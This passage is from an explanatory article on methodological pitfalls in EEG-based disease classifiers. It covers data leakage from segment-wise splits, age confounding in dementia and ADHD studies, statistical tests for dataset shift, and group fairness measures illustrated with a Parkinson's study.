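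The labels probably explain much of the difference. Sleep stages change within a recording, so extra segments can add information about how signals relate to labels. A diagnosis stays the same throughout, so 25 patients provide only 25 independent labels. Bomatter and Gouk add that an EEG can be abnormal for many reasons, from local epileptic discharges to widespread slowing, and a small group of patients will include only a few of them. They recommend running a pilot study or checking earlier work on the same task before deciding how to divide a budget between recruiting more people and recording each person for longer.

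The choice of model mattered less than the amount of data, except that LaBraM did much worse on sleep. This was partly because it could only take 15-second segments. TCN also got worse when the researchers gave it segments prepared the same way.

They then tried two ways to make up for scarce data. One was data augmentation, which creates extra training examples by altering existing ones. They multiplied each channel by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, shifted the spectrum by up to 0.3 Hz, or randomised the timing of each frequency, which keeps the power spectrum but destroys the shape of the waves. None of these helped consistently. Randomising the timing made TCN and mAtt worse at sleep staging, where certain wave shapes identify a stage, although it improved LaBraM. The frequency shift also seems too small to imitate a new person, since alpha peak frequency has a standard deviation of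 about 1 Hz among people of the same age. But a larger shift might hide the slowing that a dementia model needs to detect.

Pre-training worked better. LaBraM came pre-trained, without labels, on 16 data sets covering about 500 people. On TUAB, the pre-trained version needed 10 to 20 segments per person to match what the version without pre-training achieved with 320. It also did better with few participants, though not when labelled data were scarcest. Pre-trained LaBraM matched or outperformed the smaller models, and the results on the other two collections were similar.

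But pre-training does not always help. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) compares REVE, a newer foundation model, with a copy of the same network with random weights. The pre-trained version did better on a collection of seizure recordings but worse on CAUEEG.

### Keeping each person on one side of the split

Researchers usually estimate a model's accuracy by training it on part of their data and testing it on the rest. If they split the EEG segments at random, most people will have segments in both parts. The model can then learn to recognise each person's EEG and link it to that person's diagnosis, which doesn't help it diagnose new patients. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test data gets into training.

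Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, measured the effect using a network from an earlier publication and resting EEGs from 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia and 49 with memory complaints but no measurable impairment. The network was right 99.8% of the time when they split the data by segment, but only 53.0% of the time, no better than chance, when they kept all of each person's segments together.

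*Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026) compares ways of splitting data into training and test sets. It uses resting EEG from 149 adults, 100 of them with Parkinson's disease, and EEG from 121 children with and without ADHD who were doing a counting task. The features and type of classifier stay the same throughout, and only the split changes. The EEG segments overlap by half, so a random split could put the same stretch of recording in both the training and test data, which makes the leakage worse.

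| Study | Task | People | Split by segment | Split by person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookshire and colleagues | Alzheimer's dementia or memory complaints | 98 | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Brookshire and colleagues | Seizure or no seizure in each segment | 14 | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| Aggul | Parkinson's disease or healthy | 149 | 92.0% | 56.2% |
| Aggul | ADHD or no ADHD | 121 | 95.6% | 61.0% |

Aggul's figures are balanced accuracies, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The inflation is smallest for seizures, where the label changes within a recording, so recognising the patient does not reveal the label.

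Brookshire and colleagues examined 63 published studies that used deep learning to detect disorders from EEG, and only 17 clearly avoided putting data from the same person in both the training and test sets. Near-perfect results from the others are therefore weak evidence that a model works.

EEG may still contain information about disease despite the low figures in the table. *Leakage-Safe Empirical Benchmarking of EEG-Based Machine Learning Pipelines for Dementia Classification* (2026) tested each person with a model trained on everyone else. Models using simple spectral and connectivity features correctly classified 54 or 55 of 65 people as having Alzheimer's disease or being healthy.

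Leakage can also enter when researchers decide how long to train. Neural networks eventually start to memorise their training data, so researchers stop when performance on a separate validation set no longer improves. If they then report accuracy on that same set, the result is biased upward because they chose the stopping point at which the model did best on it. In *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025) trained over 100,000 models to compare ways of splitting the data. When one person served as both validation and test set, the network DeepConvNet classified a median of 100% of a person's segments correctly for Parkinson's disease and 91% for a three-way dementia task. With different people for validation and testing, results fell and the smallest network did best, which showed that reusing the validation set had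 favoured the larger models.

It is safest to split the data by person before doing anything that learns from it. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) warns that choosing features or channels before the split also causes leakage. It can be hard to tell which recordings come from the same person. *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG* describes a data set that reuses the same identifiers in the folders for different diagnoses, so an identifier alone does not identify one person. CAUEEG has more recordings than people but has no published patient identifiers, so outside researchers cannot be sure of keeping each person's recordings on the same side of the split.

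### Age as a stand-in for dementia

Splitting by person does not remove confounders. If the ill people in a dataset are older than the healthy ones, they will be older in both the training and test sets, so a model that detects age will still score well.

In CAUEEG, according to Hasan, Lind and colleagues (2025), in *EEG-MSAF*, the average age is 65.1 years in the group with normal cognition, 73.7 in the group with mild impairment and 76.6 in the group with dementia. The standard deviations are 9.5, 7.9 and 8.1 years. If ages follow bell curves, the probability that a random person with dementia is older than a random healthy person is

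Φ((76.6 − 65.1) / √(9.5² + 8.1²)) ≈ 0.82,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This probability is the AUROC of age alone, without any EEG. It is an approximation, since Hasan and colleagues found that the ages do not follow bell curves exactly.

*An Evidence-Aware Framework for EEG Microstate Analysis* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.81 for telling Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition in 500 CAUEEG participants. On these figures, the EEG model did no better than age alone would have, though the ages of those 500 may differ from those in the full CAUEEG collection.

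This does not prove that the model worked by estimating age, which is hard to do from older people's EEG. Hu and colleagues' network explained 25% of the age variation in people over 60, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. If a model's score followed age that closely and carried no other information, the 11.5-year difference would give it an AUROC of about 0.68, well above chance but short of 0.8. The rest could come from the disease, other confounders or a better estimate of age.

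Results from groups of similar age suggest that EEG models detect some effects of disease, not only age. *Explainable machine learning for Alzheimer's disease characterization using small-sample EEG data* covers 63 people in two groups whose average ages differed by only 1.5 years. A model with only age and sex had an AUROC of 0.58, and one with only EEG features had 0.91. Adding age and sex to the EEG features did not change the AUROC. The sample is small, so both figures are imprecise, but the difference between them is large.

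In Brookshire and colleagues' data, the patients with Alzheimer's averaged 73.9 years old and the comparison group 63.9. If ages in both groups were normally distributed, classifying everyone over 67 as having Alzheimer's would have been right about 72% of the time. Their network was right 53% of the time, so it had not even learned to detect age, which fits the finding that 98 people are too few to train on.

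Age is a risk factor for dementia, so a model may reasonably use it. But it is misleading to credit the EEG with accuracy that comes from age, because that accuracy depends on the mix of patients. In a clinic where everyone is about 75, age does not distinguish the ill from the healthy, and a model that relied on it would do little better than chance.

### The theta/beta ratio in ADHD

Age can also make results misleading in children. Some studies reported that children with ADHD have more theta and less beta power than other children, and researchers proposed the theta/beta ratio as a diagnostic test. An early multi-centre study reported a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 98%, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved an assessment based on the ratio as an aid to diagnosis.

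The theta/beta ratio also falls as healthy children grow up, partly because their aperiodic exponent drops and their alpha peak moves to a higher frequency. In the formula 10^b / f^χ, the background at 6 Hz (theta) is (20/6)^χ times as strong as at 20 Hz (beta). A child whose exponent is 0.2 higher than another's therefore has a background ratio about 27% higher, even if their rhythms are identical. A young child's slow alpha rhythm can also spill into the theta band and raise the ratio further. If the children with ADHD in a study are younger than the others, or less mature for their age, the ratio will differ between the groups.

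Strzelczyk, Vetsch and Langer (2026), in *Theta beta ratio in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder using a multiverse analysis*, tested how much the link between the theta/beta ratio and ADHD depends on researchers' choices. They analysed 1,122 people aged 5 to 22 in 576 ways, varying the frequency bands, the electrodes, how they handled the aperiodic background, and whether they included participants with medication or other diagnoses. None of the analyses found a significant overall difference between participants with the inattentive type of ADHD and those without a diagnosis. Eleven found one for the combined type, which adds hyperactivity, but chance alone would produce about 29 at the usual 5% threshold.

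Significant results were more common for interactions, meaning that the difference between the groups depended on age or alpha peak frequency. These patterns also appeared in a separate sample of 381 people. A single cut-off for all ages therefore could not work, even if the ratio carried some information about ADHD.

Strzelczyk and colleagues attribute the earlier findings largely to the aperiodic background and the alpha peak. Their data cannot show exactly what went wrong in the early studies, which had other weaknesses, including ADHD groups about five times as large as the comparison groups. *The developmental shift in aperiodic activity* likewise cites recent large studies that did not reproduce the difference and found that the groups overlap substantially.

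### Matching, stratifying and the age-only baseline

Researchers can remove age as a clue by choosing patients and healthy people of the same ages, which is called matching, but this means discarding data. CAUEEG has 459 recordings from people with normal cognition and 311 from people with dementia. If ages follow bell curves, matching one to one would keep about 195 from each group and discard nearly half of the 770. By the 1/√n rule, halving the number of people makes the gap between training and true error about 1.4 times as large. The matched group would also consist mostly of healthy people who are unusually old for their group and patients who are unusually young for theirs, so the model would learn little about anyone else. Matching on age also leaves other confounders, such as sex and medication, in place unless they are matched too.

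Stratifying keeps everyone and reports accuracy separately within narrow age bands, where age says little about diagnosis. However, the youngest and oldest bands may contain too few people in one of the groups. On the same assumption, only about 6 of CAUEEG's dementia recordings come from people under 60, and about 8 of its normal recordings from people over 85. Accuracy estimates for those bands would be close to guesses.

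An age-only baseline takes very little extra work. Researchers train a second model on age alone, or on age and sex, using the same people and splits, and report its score beside that of the EEG model. Adding a third model trained on both age and EEG is more informative, because doctors already know a patient's age and need to know what the EEG adds. The baseline does not show which features the EEG model used, and a model that beats it may still get part of its score from age-related features in the EEG.

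Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are better measures than accuracy for comparing an EEG model with a demographic baseline when few participants are affected. In *EEG-based detection of early functional brain changes in subjective cognitive decline*, only about a fifth of the participants were affected, so a model that called everyone healthy would have been right about 80% of the time. A model with demographic features had an accuracy of 89.5% and an EEG model 91.7%, but the demographic model found 63% of the affected people and the EEG model 87%.

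The baseline takes so little work that every study of a diagnostic EEG model can include it. Stratified results are worth adding when each group has enough people. Matching makes most sense at recruitment, when researchers can look for healthy people of the right age instead of discarding recordings they already have.

### The demographic table and the numbers per group

Readers can check for confounding only if a study describes the participants with each diagnosis separately. Strzelczyk and colleagues' figures for their main sample are a good example.

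| | No diagnosis | ADHD, combined type | ADHD, inattentive type |
|---|---|---|---|
| People before exclusions | 271 | 584 | 559 |
| People analysed | 228 | 429 | 465 |
| Share excluded | 16% | 27% | 17% |
| Share male | 55% | 76% | 67% |
| Average age in years (standard deviation) | 10.1 (3.5) | 9.5 (2.9) | 11.0 (3.0) |
| Regular medication, where known | – | 131 of 400 | 65 of 448 |
| Another diagnosis as well | – | 338 of 429 | 334 of 465 |

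A model could partly separate these groups by sex, and the two types of ADHD by age. Exclusions also removed more than a quarter of the participants with the combined type, probably because restless children produce more artefacts, so those who remain may be calmer than most children with this type.

A modelling study should also report the same figures for its training and test sets, the site and equipment for each group, and participants' race or ethnicity, because EEG samples leave some groups out. The figures should be actual counts of people in each group. Hasan and colleagues estimated the number of men and women in each CAUEEG group from one overall ratio, so their table cannot show whether sex and diagnosis are linked. The table also seems to swap the sexes, since it lists 287 men and 172 women with normal cognition, while the text gives about 60 men for every 100 women.

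The number of people needed for testing depends on the precision required. If a model's sensitivity is p and the test includes n ill people, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a sensitivity of 80%, a margin of 10 percentage points requires 62 ill people and a margin of 5 points requires 246. A specificity of 80% requires the same number of healthy people. Estimating both to within 10 points in each of four age bands takes 4 × 124 = 496 people, or 992 if men and women are assessed separately. Showing that two groups differ requires even more people, as a later section explains.

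Taking more segments from each patient does not reduce these numbers. Aggul had 17,056 segments from 149 adults, and his best estimate of balanced accuracy for Parkinson's disease was 63.5% (95% confidence interval 55.3% to 71.6%). Treating the segments as independent would have given a margin of error of less than one percentage point.

In cross-validation, each person takes a turn in the test set, so the same people can be used for both training and testing. But recruiting whoever comes to the clinic will not bring in enough people from the rarer groups. Researchers need to set a target for each group before they start, and they need to weight the results by each group's real share of patients when they report an overall figure. Strzelczyk and colleagues left out recordings from 85 participants with the hyperactive-impulsive type of ADHD, whose average age was under eight, because there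 were too few to divide by sex, medication and other diagnoses.

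## Measuring how far two patient groups' signals differ

A hospital that wants to use an existing EEG model can usually record its own patients long before it has confirmed diagnoses for them. Comparing those recordings with the model's training data can reveal covariate shift early, and often its source. A sensible order is to compare the patients first, then single signal features, then whole recordings.

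Researchers should start from raw recordings and process both groups identically, because a difference in filtering or artefact removal looks like a difference between patients. Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, studied models that outline the heart's left ventricle in ultrasound images from six datasets. When a model trained on one dataset did badly on another, cropping every image to the same fan-shaped field of view, without distorting its proportions, greatly improved the results in several cases, because much of the apparent shift had come from how the images were framed.

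### The patients and single features

The first step is to compare the two groups by age, sex, medication, site, amplifier, electrode type, and whether the eyes were open or closed. Checking whether the age ranges overlap is particularly important, because without overlap it is very hard to separate the effect of age from that of equipment.

Suppose the source patients average 35 years of age and the target patients 75. With the slope of 0.015 Hz a year from the first section, their alpha peaks average about 9.8 and 9.2 Hz, a difference of 0.6 Hz. Assume a standard deviation of 1 Hz in both groups. The standardised difference is

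d = (m_S − m_T) / s = 0.6 / 1 = 0.6,

where m_S and m_T are the two averages and s is the standard deviation within the groups. Unlike a p-value, d does not grow just because a study has more people, but a small study estimates it poorly. With 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around 0.6 runs from about 0.2 to 1.0.

The standardised difference only compares averages. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also picks up differences in spread and shape. Its statistic is

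D = max over x of | F_S(x) − F_T(x) |,

where F_S(x) is the share of source patients whose value is x or lower, and F_T(x) is the same share in the target group. In the example, the largest gap is at about 9.5 Hz. About 38% of the younger group and 62% of the older group have peaks below that frequency, so D is 0.24. A gap of that size is significant at the 5% level with about 67 people in each group.

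Testing many features will turn up some differences by chance. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Five frequency bands at 19 electrodes make 95 tests, so a significance level of 0.05 becomes about 0.0005 for each test. A gap of 0.24 would then need about 149 people in each group to be significant.

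### A classifier that tells the groups apart

Two groups can look alike on every single feature and still differ in how the features combine. One way to detect this is to train a model to predict which group a recording came from, often called a domain classifier. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Label every source recording 0 and every target recording 1, with equal numbers of each.
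2. Shuffle the recordings and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would give.

If the two groups have the same distribution, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart on n test recordings follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). When the groups differ in size, AUROC is easier to interpret because its chance level stays at 0.5.

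For a classifier that only has the alpha peak, the results follow directly from d. Its best rule is to assign everyone below about 9.5 Hz to the older group, which is right 62% of the time. Its AUROC is

Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.42) ≈ 0.66,

where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve below x. A classifier with more information could do much better. With ten independent features that each differed by 0.6 standard deviations, the AUROC would be about 0.91.

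Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give the probability that the test detects a real difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε and the significance level is α, the probability is approximately

Φ( (ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) ).

In the example ε is 0.118, so detecting the difference with 80% probability at the 5% level takes about 110 test people, plus those used for training. A t-test on the alpha peak alone would need about 70 people in total. The classifier is therefore an inefficient way to confirm an expected difference, but it is more useful for finding unexpected ones, because researchers can examine which features it relied on and which recordings it classified most confidently.

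Real EEG collections are often easy to tell apart. *Predicting Cognitive Tasks from Single-Channel EEG through Task-Semantic Alignment* (2026) reports that a classifier using only simple signal features identified which of nine datasets a recording came from with 78.8% balanced accuracy, compared with 11.1% by chance.

### Testing by person

The formula for chance accuracy assumes that the test examples are independent, but segments from the same person are not. Suppose a test set has 40 people with 150 segments each, and the classifier places 55% of the segments correctly. If the 6,000 segments were independent, this would be nearly eight standard deviations above chance. But if the classifier tends to put all of a person's segments in the same group, the test has closer to 40 independent results, and 55% is only 0.6 standard deviations above chance.

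Splitting the data by segment is worse still because of the leakage described in the last section. A classifier that recognises individuals can separate any two sets of people, even two random halves of one hospital's patients. Researchers should therefore split by person, average the classifier's output over each person's segments, and count one result per person. They can check the procedure by running it on two random halves of the source group, where the AUROC should be close to 0.5.

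### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two groups without training a classifier. It needs a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two recordings. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2h²)),

where x and y are two people's lists of features. It equals 1 for identical recordings and falls towards 0 as they become more different, at a rate set by the width h. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define the squared discrepancy as

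MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are two different source patients and y and y′ are two different target patients. In words, it is the average similarity within each group, added together, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. An estimate from a sample can be slightly negative.

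Researchers use a permutation test to check whether an estimated MMD is larger than chance would produce. They shuffle the group labels among people, keeping each person's segments together, then recalculate the MMD, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the original labels gave.

The table applies the measures so far to the alpha peak example, with a kernel width of 1 Hz.

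| Measure | Identical groups | Ages 35 and 75 | Groups very far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised difference | 0 | 0.6 | no upper limit |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap | 0 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Best possible accuracy of a classifier | 50% | 62% | 100% |
| AUROC of a classifier | 0.5 | 0.66 | 1 |
| MMD² | 0 | 0.067 | 1.15 |

An MMD² of 0.067 is hard to interpret by itself, and it changes with the kernel bandwidth h and the units of the features. Lopez-Paz and Oquab consider this a drawback of kernel tests, since a classifier's accuracy is easier to interpret. Unless researchers first put all features on the same scale, those with the largest numbers will dominate the result.

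Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on two collections of small images with artificial shifts, such as noise, rotation or the removal of one category. With 100 target images, the domain classifier detected 21% of the shifts, compared with 43% for the best version of the MMD and 47% for the best set of Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests. With 1,000 images, they detected 51%, 61% and 70% respectively. Most EEG studies have far fewer than 1,000 people, so the simpler tests are a reasonable place to start, though EEG may behave differently from images.

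The best method in that comparison ran the existing diagnostic model on both groups and tested whether its outputs had the same distribution. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the theory for label shift. If the model distinguishes the diagnoses reasonably well, a change in how common they are also changes how often it predicts each one. A hospital needs only the model and some recordings to run this check.

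### Distance between average covariance matrices

Many EEG models take covariance matrices as input, and for these there is a natural measure of distance. Mellot, Collas and colleagues (2024), in *Geodesic Optimization for Predictive Shift Adaptation on EEG data*, use the Riemannian distance between two matrices A and B,

δ(A, B) = ‖ log(A^(−1/2) B A^(−1/2)) ‖ = √( Σ (ln λᵢ)² ),

where log is the matrix logarithm and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of A⁻¹B. Each one compares the signal's power in B with its power in A for one particular combination of channels. If the matrices are the same, every λᵢ is 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the distance.

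To compare two groups, researchers find each group's Riemannian mean, which is the matrix with the smallest total squared distance to all the matrices in the group. They then calculate the distance between the two means. Even random halves of one group have somewhat different means, so this distance also needs a permutation test over people.

If a new amplifier doubles every voltage, the covariance matrix becomes four times as large, so with 19 channels every λᵢ is 4 and the distance is √19 × ln 4, or about 6.0. If only one channel doubles, the distance is about 1.4 when that channel is uncorrelated with the others, and larger when it is correlated with them, as EEG channels usually are. The measure is therefore very sensitive to equipment. It also does not capture differences in spread, so two groups with the same mean matrix have a distance of zero even if one is far more varied. The measure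 fails if any eigenvalue of a matrix is zero, which happens when researchers subtract the average of all channels from each channel. They then have to drop a channel or reduce the matrix to fewer dimensions first.

A large distance between two groups' signals does not show what caused it. Mellot and colleagues show that the sites in the HarMNqEEG data differ in age distribution as well as in spectra, so the distance between two sites reflects differences in both age and equipment.

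### Separating age from equipment

The simplest check is to compare people of the same age. If the alpha peak differs by 0.6 Hz between the full groups but not between the 50- to 60-year-olds in each, age probably explains the difference. If the gap remains, something else is responsible, such as equipment, medication or how the hospital selects patients.

Nugent, Namyst and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-site harmonization for magnetoencephalography spectral power data*, compared recordings from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by the same brain currents as EEG. They had resting recordings of 2,075 healthy people from 16 studies, seven of which included at least 30 people aged 20 to 30. For those seven, they compared maps of each frequency band's share of power across the brain, using a measure of agreement that is 1 when two maps are identical. The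 median agreement between studies was 0.89 for alpha but only 0.59 for beta, so people of similar age still produced quite different beta maps in different studies. Equipment may not be the only reason, because the studies also differed in their mix of men and women and in whether people kept their eyes open.

Recording the same people on both systems avoids these problems. *Evaluating portable EEG* tested 19 people on three systems. Closing the eyes raised alpha power by 3.81 on the wired BrainAmp and 3.31 on the wireless LiveAmp, but by only 1.93 on the wireless EPOC Flex. *Validation of Neuphony 8-channel EEG flex cap* reports that an eight-channel cap and a laboratory system gave different power in all four bands. The difference had one sign in delta and theta and the opposite sign in alpha and beta, so a simple difference in amplification cannot explain it.

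Results also vary between repeated recordings on the same system. *Benchmarking the utility of dry-electrode electroencephalography for clinical trials* therefore compares the agreement between devices with the agreement between recordings made on day 1 and day 8. If two systems agree as closely as one system's recordings agree a week apart, the choice between them matters little for that feature.

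When no one was recorded twice, researchers can remove the effect of age statistically and compare what remains. Nugent and colleagues fitted the power in each frequency band with a formula containing age, age squared, age cubed, sex, and whether the eyes were open. They then compared the residuals, the part of each person's value that the formula does not explain, in each of 68 brain regions. They tested whether the studies' averages differed, using analysis of variance (ANOVA), and whether their spreads differed, using Levene's test. Before any correction for site, they found both kinds of difference in every frequency band.

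As Nugent and colleagues point out, a non-significant result may only mean that the sample was too small. They therefore also measured the size of the effects. For averages they used the partial R²,

partial R² = (E_without − E_with) / E_without,

where E is the sum of squared errors of the formula without or with a term for study. It is the share of the remaining variation that the study a person took part in can explain. For spreads, they took the logarithm of each study's variance divided by the pooled variance, ignored the sign, and averaged over studies. A result of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, would mean that a typical study's variance was about double or half the pooled value.

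The accuracy of the residuals depends on the age curve. Suppose the two groups average 55 and 75 years and the older group's alpha peak is 0.6 Hz slower. The slope found by Leroy and colleagues predicts a difference of 0.3 Hz from age alone, so the other half of the gap could be due to equipment. The slope found by Pérez-Elvira and colleagues predicts 1.1 Hz, which would make the older group's peaks faster than expected. Normative z-scores depend on a published curve in the same way. Estimating the curve from the study's own patients is better, provided each site has a wide range of ages. If every source patient is about 35 and every target patient about 75, regression cannot separate the effect of age from that of site.

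Equipment can be just as hard to separate from site. Elyasi and colleagues wanted to compare ultrasound manufacturers, but among images with a known manufacturer, nearly all the images from one company came from one dataset. They therefore could not separate the effect of the manufacturer from the effect of the dataset.

### Shift and loss of accuracy

The size of a shift poorly predicts how much accuracy a model will lose. Elyasi and colleagues tried to predict the loss for each pair of datasets from measures of the distance between them, with only moderate success. Models did not necessarily do worst on the datasets that were easiest to tell apart.

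A large shift can be harmless. The amplifier that doubles every voltage moves the average covariance matrix a long way, but a model that uses only the alpha peak frequency would give the same results. Rabanser and colleagues found a real example in photographs of objects on a turntable. They trained a model on one half of the rotation and evaluated it on the other. Statistical tests clearly detected the shift, but the model's accuracy did not suffer.

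A modest shift can also do serious harm. In the alpha peak example, a classifier can barely separate the groups (AUROC 0.66), but the rule from the first section, which flags peaks below 8.5 Hz, would flag about 10% of healthy 35-year-olds and 25% of healthy 75-year-olds.

In the extreme case, a model can become much less accurate with no measurable shift in the signals. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have depression and tend to have stronger alpha on the right side of the head, while the healthy half have the mirror image. If a technician swaps the left and right electrodes, the overall distribution of signals stays the same, but a model that relies on the asymmetry gets most patients wrong. Comparing unlabelled signals cannot detect this change, which is an example of concept shift.

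Looking at a model's outputs has the same limit. *On the challenges of detecting MCI using EEG in the wild* (2025) reports tests of models for detecting mild cognitive impairment on two EEG collections, CAUEEG and GENEEG. Models trained on CAUEEG classified everyone in GENEEG as healthy, which a hospital would notice without any diagnoses. A model trained on GENEEG flagged 33% of the impaired patients in CAUEEG and 26% of the healthy ones. The overall rate of about 30% might look plausible, but the model's balanced accuracy had fallen from 0.77 to 0.54, hardly better than chance.

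Researchers need at least some diagnoses from the target group to find such failures. Rabanser and colleagues suggest starting with the cases that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target group, having an expert label them, and checking the existing model's answers against those labels. In their image experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the full sample. The check can warn of a problem but can't estimate overall accuracy, because the chosen cases are the least typical of the source group. With diagnoses from a wider sample, researchers can test for each kind of shift separately. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides tests for changes in P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X), with statistics similar enough to compare the sizes of the shifts.

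## Testing whether a model works equally well for each group

A hospital that has confirmed diagnoses for some of its own patients can count a model's errors separately for men and women, for each age band and for each ethnic group. According to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a guide for medical researchers, studies should be expected to report such results, especially when samples are large enough. It is harder to decide which measure to compare and to tell whether a gap is larger than chance would produce.

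### What to report for each group

Let Y be 1 for people who have the disease and 0 for people who don't, let Ŷ be 1 when the model flags someone, and let A be the person's group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines equalised odds as the condition that

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y)

is the same for every group a, both for y = 1 and for y = 0. With y = 1 this probability is the sensitivity, and with y = 0 it is the false alarm rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that covers only y = 1, so it asks for equal sensitivity and ignores false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, measures the departure from equalised odds as the larger of two gaps, the one in sensitivity and the one in false alarm rate.

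A group's AUROC compares ill people only with healthy people in the same group, and it does not depend on a cut-off. Calibration matters for models that output a probability. A model is calibrated within groups if, in each group, 30% of the people who receive a score of 30% are ill, and the same holds for every other score. Researchers check this by sorting each group into bins by score and comparing the average score in each bin with the share of people who are ill. KAISEN reports the error in the worst bin as well as the average error, because an average can hide large errors in one range of scores.

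The same model can look quite different depending on the measure. The table applies these measures to the example rule from the first section, which flags anyone whose alpha peak is below 8.5 Hz.

| Measure | Age 20 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 50% | 82% |
| Specificity | 93% | 73% |
| AUROC of the alpha peak | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Chance of illness at a peak of 8.5 Hz | 44% | 17% |

The AUROC is the same at both ages because the disease lowers the alpha peak by 1.5 standard deviations at both. A study that reported only AUROC would miss the 32-percentage-point difference in sensitivity, which violates equalised odds. The alpha peak is also badly calibrated as a measure of risk, because the same peak implies a much higher chance of illness in younger people.

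Meeting a fairness criterion does not guarantee good care. The age-adjusted cut-off from the first section would satisfy equalised odds exactly, but it would do so partly by missing more of the ill 80-year-olds.

### Why the criteria conflict

When a disease is more common in one group than in another, no imperfect model can meet all the criteria at once. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of a model's flags that are correct. If p is the share of a group that is ill, the definitions of these quantities give

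false alarm rate = sensitivity × p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV.

Suppose 40% of a clinic's patients over 75 have dementia and 10% of those under 60 do. If the model has 80% sensitivity and a PPV of 60% in both groups, then by the formula its false alarm rate must be 36% in the older group and 6% in the younger one. If sensitivity and specificity were instead both 80% in each group, the PPVs would be 73% and 31%, a difference like that between the memory clinic and the screening programme in the first section. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows the same conflict in a simulation of 20,000 people in two equal groups, where a score calibrated in both produced more false alarms in the group with the higher rate of the outcome.

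A short argument extends the conflict to probability scores. In a calibrated model, the average score in a group equals p, the share who are ill. Let a be the average score of the ill people and b the average score of the healthy people. Then

p = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

If a and b are the same in two groups with different prevalence p, the equation has to hold for both values of p. The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, which means the model is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues published a proof of this in 2017. The link between average score and prevalence also explains why, according to *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), a calibrated model needs recalibrating when it is used in a place where the disease is rarer or more common.

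The choice of criterion therefore depends on how the model is used, as *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) also argues. If an EEG test is used to decide who gets further examination, equal sensitivity matters most, because patients the test misses won't be examined further. If a neurologist reads the model's probability and decides what to do, calibration matters more, because a predicted probability of 30% should mean the same thing whichever group the patient belongs to. Researchers rarely know every way a model will be used, so it is best to report sensitivity, specificity, AUROC and calibration for each group, along with the number of ill and healthy people in it.

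### The Parkinson's study of men and women

Kurbatskaya, Jaramillo-Jimenez and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of sex differences in a resting-EEG model, reported in *Assessing gender fairness in EEG-based machine learning detection of Parkinson's disease*. They pooled recordings of 84 people with Parkinson's disease and 85 without, from Medellín in Colombia, Turku in Finland, and Iowa City and San Diego in the United States. The model used the relative power in each frequency band at 29 electrodes. They trained it on 118 people and tested it on the other 51.

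| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 32 | 19 |
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 63.7% |
| Sensitivity | 88.4% | 46.1% |
| Specificity | 74.3% | 88.0% |
| People with Parkinson's whom the model found | about 12 of 14 | about 5 of 11 |
| Healthy people whom the model cleared | about 13 of 18 | about 7 of 8 |

The percentages are averages over resampled versions of the test group, and the counts in the last two rows are the whole numbers that fit those averages. The training data included 61 women and 57 men (the published totals minus the test group), so a shortage of women in training cannot explain the gap.

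Accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison because it depends on how many people in each group are ill. About 58% of the women tested had Parkinson's, compared with 44% of the men, and the model was much worse at identifying ill women than healthy ones. If 44% of the women had been ill, the same model's accuracy for women would have been about 70%, and the gap between men and women would have shrunk from 17 points to 11.

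The gap is also very uncertain. Its standard error is

√(0.805 × 0.195 / 32 + 0.637 × 0.363 / 19) = 0.131,

so a simple 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is 16.8 ± 25.6 points, or from about −9 to +42. The data fit a model that is much worse for women, and also one that is slightly better for them. The gap in sensitivity, 42 points, is stronger evidence, but it comes from 25 people with Parkinson's. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for it.

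To find how many people such a study needs, researchers choose a significance level, usually 5%, and a power, which is the probability of detecting a gap that really exists. For a power of 80%, the number in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

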